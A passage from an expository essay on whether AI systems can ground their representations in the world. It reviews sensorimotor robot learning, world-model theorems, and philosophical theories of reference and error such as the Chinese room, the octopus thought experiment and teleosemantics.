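The method also requires inputs that contain enough information to distinguish the different arrangements of the lights while the head is still. The surroundings have to stay still in the first step and move in enough different ways in the second. In the simulation, the sensors also responded without delay. What the agent treats as spatial depends on its body too. Terekhov and O'Regan simulated an agent whose retina could slide but not turn, so it would treat an object's position as spatial but not its orientation. They also described an agent in a world of sounds that develops the same kind of structure for changes in pitch. The method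 finds a pattern of changes that cancel, and such a pattern can come from sources other than physical space.

The algorithm counted 27 dimensions of change but did not find objects, because it did not divide those dimensions into nine lights with three each. Philipona and colleagues called extracting objects their "ultimate goal". The six movements the algorithm found were arbitrary mixtures of sliding and turning, which it could not yet separate. *A Formal Account of Structuring Motor Actions With Sensory Prediction* (Godon, Argentieri and Gas, 2020) lists later work in the same tradition on how an agent can represent its own body, the space around it and objects.

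### Kittens in a carousel

The best-known evidence that animals need to act to learn to see comes from a 1963 experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein. They raised kittens in the dark, except for three hours a day in a lit carousel that held two kittens at a time. One could walk, and its movements pulled the other around in a small carrier, so both saw similar things. Held and Hein then tested the kittens on a visual cliff, a glass surface with a shallow drop under one side and a deep drop under the other. The kittens that had walked avoided the deep side, while those that had ridden showed no sign of telling the two sides apart. Held and Hein concluded that visual skills can develop only through self-produced movement.

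In a follow-up published in 1970, Hein and colleagues covered one of a kitten's eyes while it walked and the other while it rode in the carrier. The kitten later succeeded on the cliff with the eye it had used for walking and failed with the other. General timidity or sluggishness caused by riding can't explain this difference.

Other researchers had difficulty replicating the carousel result. In 1988, Walk and colleagues suggested that the passive kittens had paid less attention. They gave some passive kittens toy cars to watch, and these kittens learned to distinguish the two sides of the cliff. Inattention could also explain the follow-up with one eye covered, if kittens paid less attention whenever they were riding. An animal in a carrier is also not completely passive, since it can still move its eyes. Hein later proposed, in *Report of Progress and Proposed Studies*, that eye movements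 might provide an innate link between vision and movement.

Experiments on people also had mixed results. Held and colleagues found that people wearing prisms that shifted their view to one side learned to correct for the shift when they walked, but not when someone pushed them in a wheelchair. Other researchers found that people could adapt without moving themselves. By the late 1970s, most researchers thought that self-produced movement helps but isn't essential.

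The philosopher Alva Noë and the psychologist J. Kevin O'Regan, who later worked on the simulated rat, gave movement a more fundamental role. *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness* (2001) proposes that "seeing is a way of acting". On this theory, someone sees a cup because they have a practical grasp of how their visual input would change if they moved their eyes, leaned forward or walked around it. They don't have to be moving at the time. The experience of seeing isn't produced by an internal picture of the world.

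Critics objected that the theory equates visual awareness with attention and so leaves out our experience of things in view that we aren't attending to. The psychologist James Gibson had already argued that passive movement should be enough, because the same changes in light reach the eye whether we move ourselves or are moved. The theory is mainly about conscious experience, so someone could reject it as an account of consciousness and still accept that a useful representation of a cup includes what the cup would look like from the other side.

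### Robots that learn from recordings

Simulations let researchers vary one condition at a time. In *Unsupervised Emergence of Spatial Structure from Sensorimotor Prediction*, Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz (2018) trained networks to predict a simulated agent's next sensory input from its current input and its motor states before and after a movement. They compared three kinds of experience. If the world moved whenever the agent did, they expected the network to learn nothing about space. If the world always stayed still, it should learn which of the sensor's positions are neighbours. If the world stayed still during each of the agent's movements but shifted between them, it should also learn the distances between positions. They report that networks given the third kind of experience learned both the neighbours and the distances.

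The agent chose its movements at random in all three cases. A second network given only a recording of the same motor states and inputs could have learned just as much. The experiment therefore shows that a consistent link between movements and their results helps learning, but not that the learner has to make the movements itself.

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) first trained a video network on more than a million hours of video without any information about actions. They then froze it and trained a second network, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of recordings of a real robot arm operated by people using remote control. The recordings included failed attempts and had no labels for the task or for success. Each action was seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its orientation and one for how far it opened or closed. The second network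 learned to predict the video network's representation of the next frame from the frames and actions so far.

To control an arm, the system receives a picture of the goal. It searches for the actions a₁, …, a_T that minimise

‖P(a₁, …, a_T; z, s) − z_goal‖₁

Here P is the predicted representation after those actions, z is the representation of the current picture, s is the gripper's current state and z_goal is the representation of the goal picture. The program tries 800 random action sequences, keeps the best ones and samples new ones close to them. After ten rounds it carries out the first action, then plans again from the new picture.

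Assran and colleagues tested the system in two laboratories that did not appear in the training recordings, using the same model of robot arm. They compared it with Octo, a system that learns to imitate recorded movements. Each system made ten attempts per task in each laboratory.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
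| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

For the pick-and-place tasks, people also supplied pictures of two intermediate stages, which is probably why the scores are higher than for grasping alone. Octo had trained on over a million robot recordings, far more than V-JEPA 2-AC, but the systems differ in so many other ways that the comparison doesn't show how much V-JEPA 2-AC gained from passive video.

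Predicting representations also saved time. V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds to plan an action, while a system that generated video took four minutes and tried only a tenth as many possibilities. *From Generation to Simulation*, a 2026 survey, cites work that attributes the success of such planners to the combination of predicting representations and including actions.

The system was sensitive to the camera's position, and the researchers tried several positions by hand before finding one that worked well. The recorded actions are measured relative to the robot's base, which is often out of view, so a picture may not show which way "forward" is. A map of sensors has the same kind of ambiguity when nothing fixes its orientation. A robot could work out which way is forward by making one small test movement and watching where its gripper goes.

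In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained prediction networks of up to 8 billion parameters on 6,692 hours of recorded actions from 12 types of robot. In a simulated kitchen, moving the arm to a given position required about 10²⁰ arithmetic operations of training, and doing so without dropping an object required about three times as many. Networks began to steer around obstacles at about 10²¹ operations, and none succeeded at pushing an object towards a target until about 10²². In the pushing test, the arm started and finished in the same place, so the goal picture differed from the first picture only in the object's position. The order in which these abilities appeared may partly reflect how far ahead each task requires the system to plan, rather than how difficult the underlying concepts are.

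On a real robot arm, the largest network grasped an object in 67% of attempts, lifted one in 50%, and picked one up and placed it in 27%. The network was given a single goal picture, which makes the pick-and-place task much harder than Assran and colleagues' version. Passive video still mattered, because the networks improved predictably only with the newer video encoder described in *V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, 2026), and not with the one from V-JEPA 2.

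Both systems were given information about their bodies that the simulated rat had to discover. V-JEPA 2-AC received the gripper's position and orientation as separate, meaningful numbers, and RoboJEPA's networks also received labels for the type of robot and camera. Both learned from recordings what actions do, but people had already specified what counted as an action.

### What a capable agent must encode

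Other research examines what an agent that already acts well must have learned. Many agents learn to choose actions without a built-in model of the world. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that if such an agent can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals, its behaviour must contain a model of its environment.

Their proof extracts this model from the agent's choices. Suppose pressing a button opens a door with some unknown probability. A robot must choose between two goals, making the door open more than k times in 100 presses or making it open k times or fewer. It turns left to commit to the first goal or right to commit to the second. A capable robot picks the more likely outcome. If it picks "more than k" for every k below 70 and "k or fewer" from 70 upwards, the door must open about 70% of the time. The robot's choices reveal this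 probability even if no part of its program was designed to store it.

Let P be the true probability that an action leads to a certain state, and P̂ the estimate that an observer extracts from the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues prove that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

where n is the largest number of steps in the agent's goals. The agent's chance of achieving any goal must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. For P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 7 percentage points when n is 101, and about 2 when n is 1,001. Agents that pursue longer goals must therefore have more accurate models. An agent whose goals concern only the very next step needs no such model, and the researchers prove that nobody could extract one from its behaviour.

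They also tested the method on simulated agents in a world with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions, but the extracted models were still accurate on average.

The theorem assumes a finite world with unchanging rules, in which the agent can observe everything and reach any state from any other. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that observe only part of their surroundings and shows that less general agents must contain a model too.

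These proofs establish less about grounding than the papers' titles may suggest. They start from a given list of states, such as "door open", and don't explain how an agent could learn to recognise an open door from pixels. They show that the information is in the agent's behaviour, but not that the agent uses it to plan. They also apply regardless of how the agent learned. In the experiment, the agents learned from records of random actions.

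Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can achieve every goal in its environment without knowing which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. If none of its actions moves the lever separately from the lamp, it can plan perfectly well without knowing whether the lever is a switch. It would need to know this if someone later disconnected the electromagnet.

### First-hand and recorded experience

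People who think that grounding requires a body can argue that a body lets the learner choose what to try. A recording contains only the actions that somebody took. If nobody raised the lever while the lamp was off, watching the recording again won't show what happens then, but a learner with an arm can try it. Enactivists, who treat perception as a kind of skilled activity, add that acting gives the learner a standard of success. Someone reaching for a glass finds out whether they have got hold of it, while the frames of a video don't count as successes or failures until somebody sets a goal.

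The case for recorded experience is that a learner can use only the information that reaches it. If one program drives a robot and another later receives the complete log of commands and camera readings in order, the second can infer anything from that experience that the first could. The first program has the advantage of choosing what to do next, but this matters less when the log is large and varied. V-JEPA 2-AC could grasp cups in new laboratories although it had made none of the movements it learned from.

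The evidence suggests that a system can learn what actions do from recorded experience if the log includes the commands and the actions vary enough. Ordinary video lacks the commands. The SAYCam recordings from children's head cameras, for instance, don't include what the children were trying to do with their hands. Every useful log also came from a real or simulated body, so a learner needs a record of something acting more than it needs a body of its own.

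### Weight, graspability and one's own body

Some concepts depend on action much more than others. A network can learn a good deal about faces from photographs, but two identical closed boxes look the same even if one contains bricks. Lifting them reveals the difference. Holding a mass m still takes an upward force of mg, about 5 newtons for half a kilogram and 50 for five kilograms. Video provides some indirect evidence, such as the posture of someone carrying a box. Collisions also reveal relative masses, because when two objects collide and other forces are negligible,

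m₁Δv₁ = −m₂Δv₂

If one ball slows by 2 metres per second when two balls collide, and the other speeds up by 1, the first has half the mass of the second. But most things in a house never collide in front of a camera, and acting on them doesn't help if the learner can't sense effort. V-JEPA 2-AC received positions and orientations but no forces, and Godon and colleagues say that their mathematical framework leaves out the effort behind a movement.

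Whether an object can be grasped depends on the hand as well as the object. V-JEPA 2-AC's gripper could hold a cup by putting one finger inside and closing on the rim, but to hold the box, it first had to open its fingers wide enough. A person could easily pick up either, so recordings of human hands are an unreliable guide to what a two-fingered gripper can hold. Assran and colleagues used recordings from the same model of arm that they tested.

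A learner's own body is the hardest of these to learn about second-hand, because a recording of another body contains no information about how the learner's own responds to commands. The simulated rat shows what first-hand evidence could look like. Six of its 14 effective controls produced changes that movements of the lights could also produce. The other eight, which turned each eye in three ways and varied the light entering it, had effects that no movement of the lights could reproduce. Philipona and colleagues suggested that changes affecting only the body might reveal how its parts move, but they had not yet worked out how to find those changes.

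## When a representation is about something in the world

Suppose a trained network has a feature that is active for nearly every face and occasionally for an electrical socket with two slots above a round hole. Calling the socket case a mistake, as most people would, assumes that the feature represents faces. If it represents faces and sockets, or pale shapes with three dark spots, the network is right every time. This is the disjunction problem from the example of horses and cows on dark nights. A record of when the feature was active can't solve it, because all three descriptions fit.

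Resemblance can't solve it either, since the socket looks like a face too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, the philosopher Dennis Stampe drew attention to a similar problem in 1977 with identical twins, Judy and Trudy. A photograph of Judy looks just as much like Trudy, but it is of Judy because she played the right part in producing it. Many philosophers have since looked to causes to explain what a representation is about.

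### Causes and information

On the simplest causal theory, a state represents whatever causes it, so it can never misrepresent anything. If an electrical socket activates a face feature, sockets are among the feature's causes, so the feature represents sockets as well as faces.

The philosopher Fred Dretske started from information instead. In Dretske's terms, a state R indicates a condition C if C holds and

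Pr(C | R) = 1

given suitable background conditions. Suppose the feature is active 1,000 times in a test, 980 times for faces and 20 times for sockets. The probability of a face is then 0.98, so the feature doesn't indicate faces. It does indicate "a face or a socket". Indication can never be wrong, in the same way that smoke can't indicate a fire that never happened.

One could count only what happens under normal conditions, such as good light and a clear view. This excludes sockets if the feature responds to them only in blurred pictures, but some sockets may activate it in sharp pictures too. A theory must also explain why the feature represents the face and not the pattern of pixels. This is the distality problem, which arose earlier with the phone that a printed photograph could unlock. The network computes the feature from the pixels, so when the feature is active, the probability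 that a suitable pattern is present is always 1, while the probability of a face is 0.98. A theory that picks the most reliable cause will pick the pixels. Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, call solving both problems at once "the hard problem" for theories that use only causes and probabilities.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor proposed in 1987 that mistakes depend on correct uses, but not the other way around. Sockets activate the feature only because faces do, so if faces stopped activating it, sockets would too. Faces would still activate it if sockets stopped doing so.

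Researchers could test something like this by editing a network's parameters. If they can remove the response to sockets without changing the response to faces, half of Fodor's condition holds. The other half is harder to test because the result depends on how they remove the response to faces. If the feature detects only three dark spots on a pale shape, both responses depend on the response to that pattern, and by Fodor's rule the feature represents the pattern. There is a stronger case that a feature represents faces if it also uses hair, skin and the outline of the head.

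Training by error correction easily produces causal links between faces and a feature. It can also make the feature a more reliable sign of faces, though rarely a perfect one. It might produce the one-way dependence that Fodor wanted, but the usual training objectives don't require it.

### What training selects for

Dretske later proposed that a representation is a state with the function of indicating something. A thing can have a function and fail to perform it. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because past hearts helped their owners survive and reproduce by pumping blood, which explains why hearts still exist. A heart that stops still has that function. Ruth Millikan and other philosophers developed theories of content along these lines. On such a theory, the response to the socket is an error if the network has the feature because the feature responded to faces.

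The selection doesn't have to take place over generations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) lists proposals in which functions come from learning, from conditioning, or from a process that keeps some states and discards others. Training a network resembles these because the parameters have their present values as a result of their effect on the penalty, and this kind of explanation is the core of the theory. One could object that a training program calculates each change rather than choosing among existing variants, but the effect on the penalty still explains the values.

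The function then depends on the training task. A network might be trained to fill in the hidden half of a picture. In the earlier example, a certain spot falls on an eye and is dark in 90% of faces. If the picture shows a socket, one of the slots may be in the same place. The network then correctly predicts that the spot is dark, so treating the socket as a face causes no error at that spot.

Suppose another spot falls on the hairline and is also dark in 90% of faces. On the socket, this spot is white plastic, to which the network gave a probability of only 0.1. The socket therefore does count as an error here, with a penalty of −log₂ 0.1, or 3.3 bits. But if sockets appear in one picture in 100,000, the error adds only about 0.00003 bits to the average penalty, and training may never remove it.

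A feature can also be wrong often and still keep its function. Coelho Mollo and Millière give the example of prey animals, which frequently react to predators that aren't there because a false alarm is much less harmful than a missed predator. The 98% from the test therefore doesn't settle what the feature represents, and a feature that scored 2% could still represent faces.

According to PhilPapers' *Teleological accounts of mental content*, the main objection to these theories is that functions are too indeterminate to settle what a state represents. For example, real faces and face-like patterns of pixels nearly always occurred together in the training pictures, so it is unclear whether the network acquired the feature because it responded to faces or because it responded to the patterns.

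Millikan determines what a representation is about by looking at what uses it. *Teleosemantics* (2016) explains this with monkeys' alarm calls, distinguishing the "producer" of a call from its "consumer", the monkey that responds. If the listeners run up a tree, and this helps them only when a leopard is near, the call is about leopards.

In the network that completes pictures, the later layers that produce the missing pixels are the consumer. They succeed whenever the pixels are right, even if the picture shows a waxwork, so this training gives little reason to say that the feature represents living people's faces. If engineers put the feature into a robot and trained the robot to turn towards people who can answer a question, turning towards a socket or a waxwork would fail, however face-like the pixels were. Error correction can meet Millikan's condition in this case because the robot's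 success depends on whether a person is there.

### Words that belong to a community

In 1975 the philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out that many people can't tell an elm from a beech. When they say "elm", they still refer to elms, because they belong to a community in which some people can tell the difference. Putnam called this the division of linguistic labour.

If a network outputs "face" for a socket, Putnam's account explains why that is a mistake. English speakers decide what "face" covers, and they don't count sockets. This explanation requires the network to be using their word rather than merely producing the same letters. Training on labels or captions brings its use closer to theirs, because English speakers supply the corrections. A network trained only on unlabelled images has no shared word, so Putnam's account doesn't explain what its face feature represents.

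Whether correction makes a network part of the community is disputed. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that it doesn't. Following the philosophers Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom, they hold that a speaker who makes a claim takes responsibility for it and can be asked for reasons. In their view, feedback during training changes a model's outputs but doesn't make it responsible for anything. Putnam's point about elms requires less of speakers, since someone who knows almost nothing about trees can still use the word "elm", provided they intend to use it as others do. It is unclear whether a network has anything that plays the role of this intention.

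### Searle's answer to the robot reply

In 1980, the philosopher John Searle published the best-known argument against machine understanding. He imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The person matches the shapes of the characters to rules and passes back answers as good as a Chinese speaker's, but understands none of them. A computer running a program does the same kind of thing, so Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding.

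According to the "robot reply", the Chinese room lacks only a connection to the world. A computer inside a robot, with a camera and arms, could see and handle the things its symbols stand for. Harnad similarly proposed grounding symbols in the senses.

Searle answered that the robot reply concedes that manipulating symbols isn't enough, because it adds causal relations with the outside world. He also argued that these additions don't help, because the person could sit inside the robot. Some of the Chinese characters would then come from the camera, and some of those the person passed back would move the arms, but the person wouldn't know this. If the camera pointed at a socket and the character for "face" arrived, the person couldn't tell that it was the wrong character.

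A defender of the robot can reply that the theories of selected function concern the part a state plays in the whole robot, not what the person inside it knows. According to those theories, cells in the visual cortex represent edges without knowing what an edge is, and the person is like one of these cells. Searle's argument is also about understanding, so someone could agree that the robot understands nothing and still hold that one of its internal states represents faces and has misrepresented a socket.

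### The octopus

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar argument about language models, using a thought experiment. Two castaways on neighbouring islands send each other messages in English through an underwater cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the things the castaways talk about, but it learns the statistical patterns in their messages. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering one of the castaways in the other's place.

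Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate. They argue that nobody could recover these intentions from the form of the messages alone. They predict that the octopus in their thought experiment will eventually fail. If a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult, the octopus couldn't give a suitable answer, because it has no experience of coconuts or catapults.

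Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models often give plausible replies to questions of this kind. But those models learned from vastly more text than two castaways could send, including many descriptions of coconuts and catapults. Their success shows that behaviour is a poor basis for the argument when a system has learned from that much text. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore consider a version in which the castaways never notice the change, and ask whether the octopus's messages would still lack meaning of their own.

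They think the argument separates form from meaning too sharply. People often mention events in the order they happened, as in Caesar's "veni, vidi, vici", and words for things that go together tend to appear together. The messages therefore carry information about the islands as well as about English. The octopus has an indirect connection to coconuts, since the coconuts affected the castaways who wrote the messages.

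Ramidi and Scharp suggest giving the octopus a camera, so that it could match its pictures with the castaways' words without being given any matched pairs. Experiments on blind matching give this some support, but the most successful systems matched photographs with captions people had written about photographs. The castaways would be discussing repairs and food, while the octopus would mostly film fish on the seabed. Bender and Koller's claim is also about learners that have only text, so an octopus with a camera doesn't refute it.

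### Reference without a body

Coelho Mollo and Millière build on theories of selected function. They hold that a state inside a network refers to something in the world only if it carries information about that thing, perhaps through a long chain of causes. Training must also have selected the state because it carried that information.

They argue that language models meet the first condition through the people who wrote the training text. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think and talk about it because they have learned about it from others. A language model also learns from others, but unlike a person, it depends on them for everything it learns.

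The second condition is harder to meet, since training to predict text seems to select only for predicting text. Their main answer is preference tuning, a later stage of training in which people typically compare a model's answers and the model is adjusted to give more of the kinds they prefer. If raters prefer accurate answers, training selects internal states that help the model answer accurately, and accuracy depends on how things are in the world. Suppose a model labels a photograph of a socket as a person, and a rater marks this wrong because there is no person in the picture. Repeated corrections of this kind could give a feature the function of representing people.

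But raters reward answers they believe are correct, so if a waxwork fools them, they will reward the model for calling it a person. One could therefore say that training selected the feature for matching raters' judgments rather than the facts, which is a version of the problem about faces and face-like pixels. Raters are rarely wrong when they can check the facts, so the objection matters most where checking is difficult.

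Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that prediction alone can be enough in narrow domains. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a network trained only to predict moves in written records of Othello, a board game in which players place discs and turn over their opponent's. The network developed internal directions that recorded whether each square was empty, held the current player's disc or held the opponent's. When researchers changed a square from the opponent's to the current player's inside the network, its predictions changed to fit the altered board, which shows that it was using this information.

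In Othello, the moves determine the position exactly, so there are few rival accounts of what those directions represent. Photographs allow far more, because a feature for face-like shapes could predict most of the same pixels as a feature for faces. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves treat games as a special case.

If they are right, having several senses isn't enough for reference. They consider CLIP, which matches images with text, a poor candidate because its training doesn't select for states with functions involving the world. But faces help cause both photographs and their captions, so matching the two arguably selects for tracking faces, much as predicting moves selects for tracking the board.

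Having a body isn't sufficient either. In SayCan, a 2022 system, a language model divides an instruction into steps a robot can carry out. The robot's successes and failures never change the language model, so its states still refer to whatever they referred to before. Some newer robot systems learn to choose actions from combinations of images, instructions and recorded movements. Coelho Mollo and Millière consider these more interesting because training selects some of their internal states for helping to produce successful actions.

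The historical condition has a strange consequence for a "Swamp LLM", an untrained network whose random parameters happen to match those of a trained one exactly. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that its states would refer to nothing, at least at first, because it has no history. So although the two networks would respond identically to every face and socket, only the trained one would be making mistakes. On this view, researchers cannot establish what a network's features represent by testing the finished network unless they also know how it was trained. Some people will see this as a reason to reject the historical condition.

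Others object that the conditions are too easy to meet. A reader commenting on Coelho Mollo and Millière's summary of their argument pointed out that engineers also tune the internal states of simple industrial controllers to guide successful behaviour. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what reference achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that reference is the relevant kind of grounding but considers the problem unsolved.

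Even a modest kind of reference can be useful, because it explains mistakes. If training selected the feature for responding to faces, we can call its response to the socket a mistake and try to correct it. But Coelho Mollo and Millière also warn that networks may have "alien" contents that don't match human concepts. The feature might represent a category that helps with prediction and includes faces and some sockets, but that people have no word for, in which case its response to the socket wouldn't be a mistake.

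### Borrowed grounding and shared patterns

Floridi and colleagues argue that language models get around the grounding problem without solving it. They represent people, texts, models and the world as sets, with arrows for the relations between them. An arrow for experience runs directly from people to the world. The path through the language model has no such arrow and instead starts with text that people have already connected to the world and ends when a person interprets the output. In their view, the model learns that people say "Paris is the capital of France" but not that Paris is the capital.

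They also define error in terms of people. For a person in situation h, let P_human(h) be the set of claims that an idealised reader could draw from reliable content, and P_AI(h) the set of claims that a user reads in the model's output. The output is sound if

P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

For a photograph of a socket on a white wall, the output "a white wall" is sound under this definition, though incomplete. Adding "and a face" makes it unsound, because a careful person wouldn't draw that conclusion. We can judge this without knowing what any of the model's features represent. The definition measures agreement with reliable human sources, so a false claim that those sources support still counts as sound.

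The diagram describes their position clearly but doesn't prove it. In leaving out the arrow, they assume that training on text can't connect a model to the world, which is the question in dispute. Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that the connection depends on people, but reply that such a process can still produce states that refer to things in the world, as it does when someone learns about uranium from a book. That reader does have an advantage, because they have seen metal and felt heat, whereas a model trained only on text has learned everything second-hand.

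Floridi and colleagues extend their argument to images and robots. They regard a digital photograph as another human-made representation, and a robot's sensor readings as data rather than experience. Wu and colleagues found components in networks that used information from a photograph to predict a word, but Floridi and colleagues consider this only a more elaborate way around the problem. The argument is weaker here than for text, because people design a camera and its file format but don't write the contents of the recordings. A security camera can record an empty hallway for months, and light from a wall socket determines some of the pixel values without anyone describing the socket.

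Their objection to such systems therefore depends mainly on the difference between processing data and having experience. A robot trained on its own successes and failures could meet the requirements for reference if causes and history are enough, but error correction alone won't suffice if reference requires experience. Floridi and colleagues accept that it is still contentious whether connecting sensing and acting much more closely could ever count as genuine grounding.

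Ramidi and Scharp require less, proposing that a model's outputs have meaning if its words occur together in the right patterns and if patterns in the world caused those patterns in the right way. They quote the philosopher Anders Søgaard, who observes that people describing a hike use words such as "mountain", "trail" and "camping" because they encounter those things together. The causal requirement helps with Newman's objection, because a pattern that merely happens to fit the world doesn't meet it.

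Ramidi and Scharp's proposal helps somewhat with the socket. Faces occur with necks, hats and shoulders, while sockets occur with cables and skirting boards. If the rest of the network associates the feature with necks and hats, that is a reason to say that the feature represents faces and that its response to the socket is an error. But Ramidi and Scharp don't develop an account of error. They also allow that some parts of a system of representations, such as the word "dragon", aren't about anything real, so a feature could belong to a meaningful system without referring to faces. They acknowledge that their solution is only a sketch. Most of the difficulty is in explaining what it means to cause a pattern "in the right way", which Dretske, Fodor and Millikan were also trying to explain.

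### Is a format more than a regularity?

File formats raise a further problem because people invented them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes thoughts, which may have content without any agreement between people, from signs such as "%", which means "percent" only because people agree it does. The layout of a JPEG file also depends on agreement. Every JPEG file begins with the bytes 255 and 216, but any other rare pair would have worked if everyone had adopted it.

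David Lewis defined a convention roughly as a regularity that people follow because they expect others to follow it, when a different one would have worked as well. Knowing that JPEG is a format therefore involves knowing that people chose its rules so that one program could read what another had written, as well as knowing which bytes follow which.

Imagine a learner that predicts the bytes of JPEG files perfectly, giving every possible next byte exactly the right probability. Then imagine a natural process that happens to produce the same files with the same frequencies. The learner would make the same predictions in both cases, although only the first involves a convention. Its predictions therefore can't show that it knows about the convention.

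Perfect prediction doesn't show which files break the rules, either. As with the socket, how often something happens doesn't determine whether it is a mistake. The JPEG standard allows arithmetic coding in place of Huffman coding, but few programs use it. Suppose that one file in 10,000 uses arithmetic coding, while failed downloads have cut short one in 100. The learner will correctly treat the damaged files as 100 times more common, even though they violate the standard and the files with arithmetic coding don't.

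Training could supply a standard of correctness. If Pérez and colleagues had also rewarded their network for writing files that opened, then on a theory of selected function, some of its states could have acquired the function of following the format. But the standard would be what the decoder accepts, and a library as lenient as the one in that experiment would accept many files that violate the written rules.

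A network that followed a file format's rules correctly might still not represent them as a convention, just as a child can speak grammatical English before learning that other languages exist. A learner given the same photographs as JPEG, PNG and TIFF files could discover that one picture can have several encodings. This would be evidence that the layout of the bytes is separate from the content, but not that people had agreed on the layout, since the same fact can also leave different traces in nature. For example, a tree's rings and its height both reflect its age.

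A learner could also find out from the bytes that fine colour detail is missing. To learn why, it would need information about human eyesight, which the format's rules don't contain.

A language model can learn directly from documents that a committee called the Joint Photographic Experts Group wrote the JPEG standard, and that programs have to follow it to exchange pictures. On Putnam's account, the model could use the word "JPEG" to refer to the format without being able to decode a single block, as most people who email photographs do. The perfect byte predictor, by contrast, could write flawless JPEG files without representing them as following anyone's rules.

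A learner could represent faces from JPEG bytes without knowing that the format is a convention. Light from a person's face reaches the camera's sensor, and software turns the sensor's readings into bytes, so the bytes are causally linked to the face whether or not the learner knows about the software. Similarly, people recognise a friend's voice on the telephone without knowing how the telephone encodes it.
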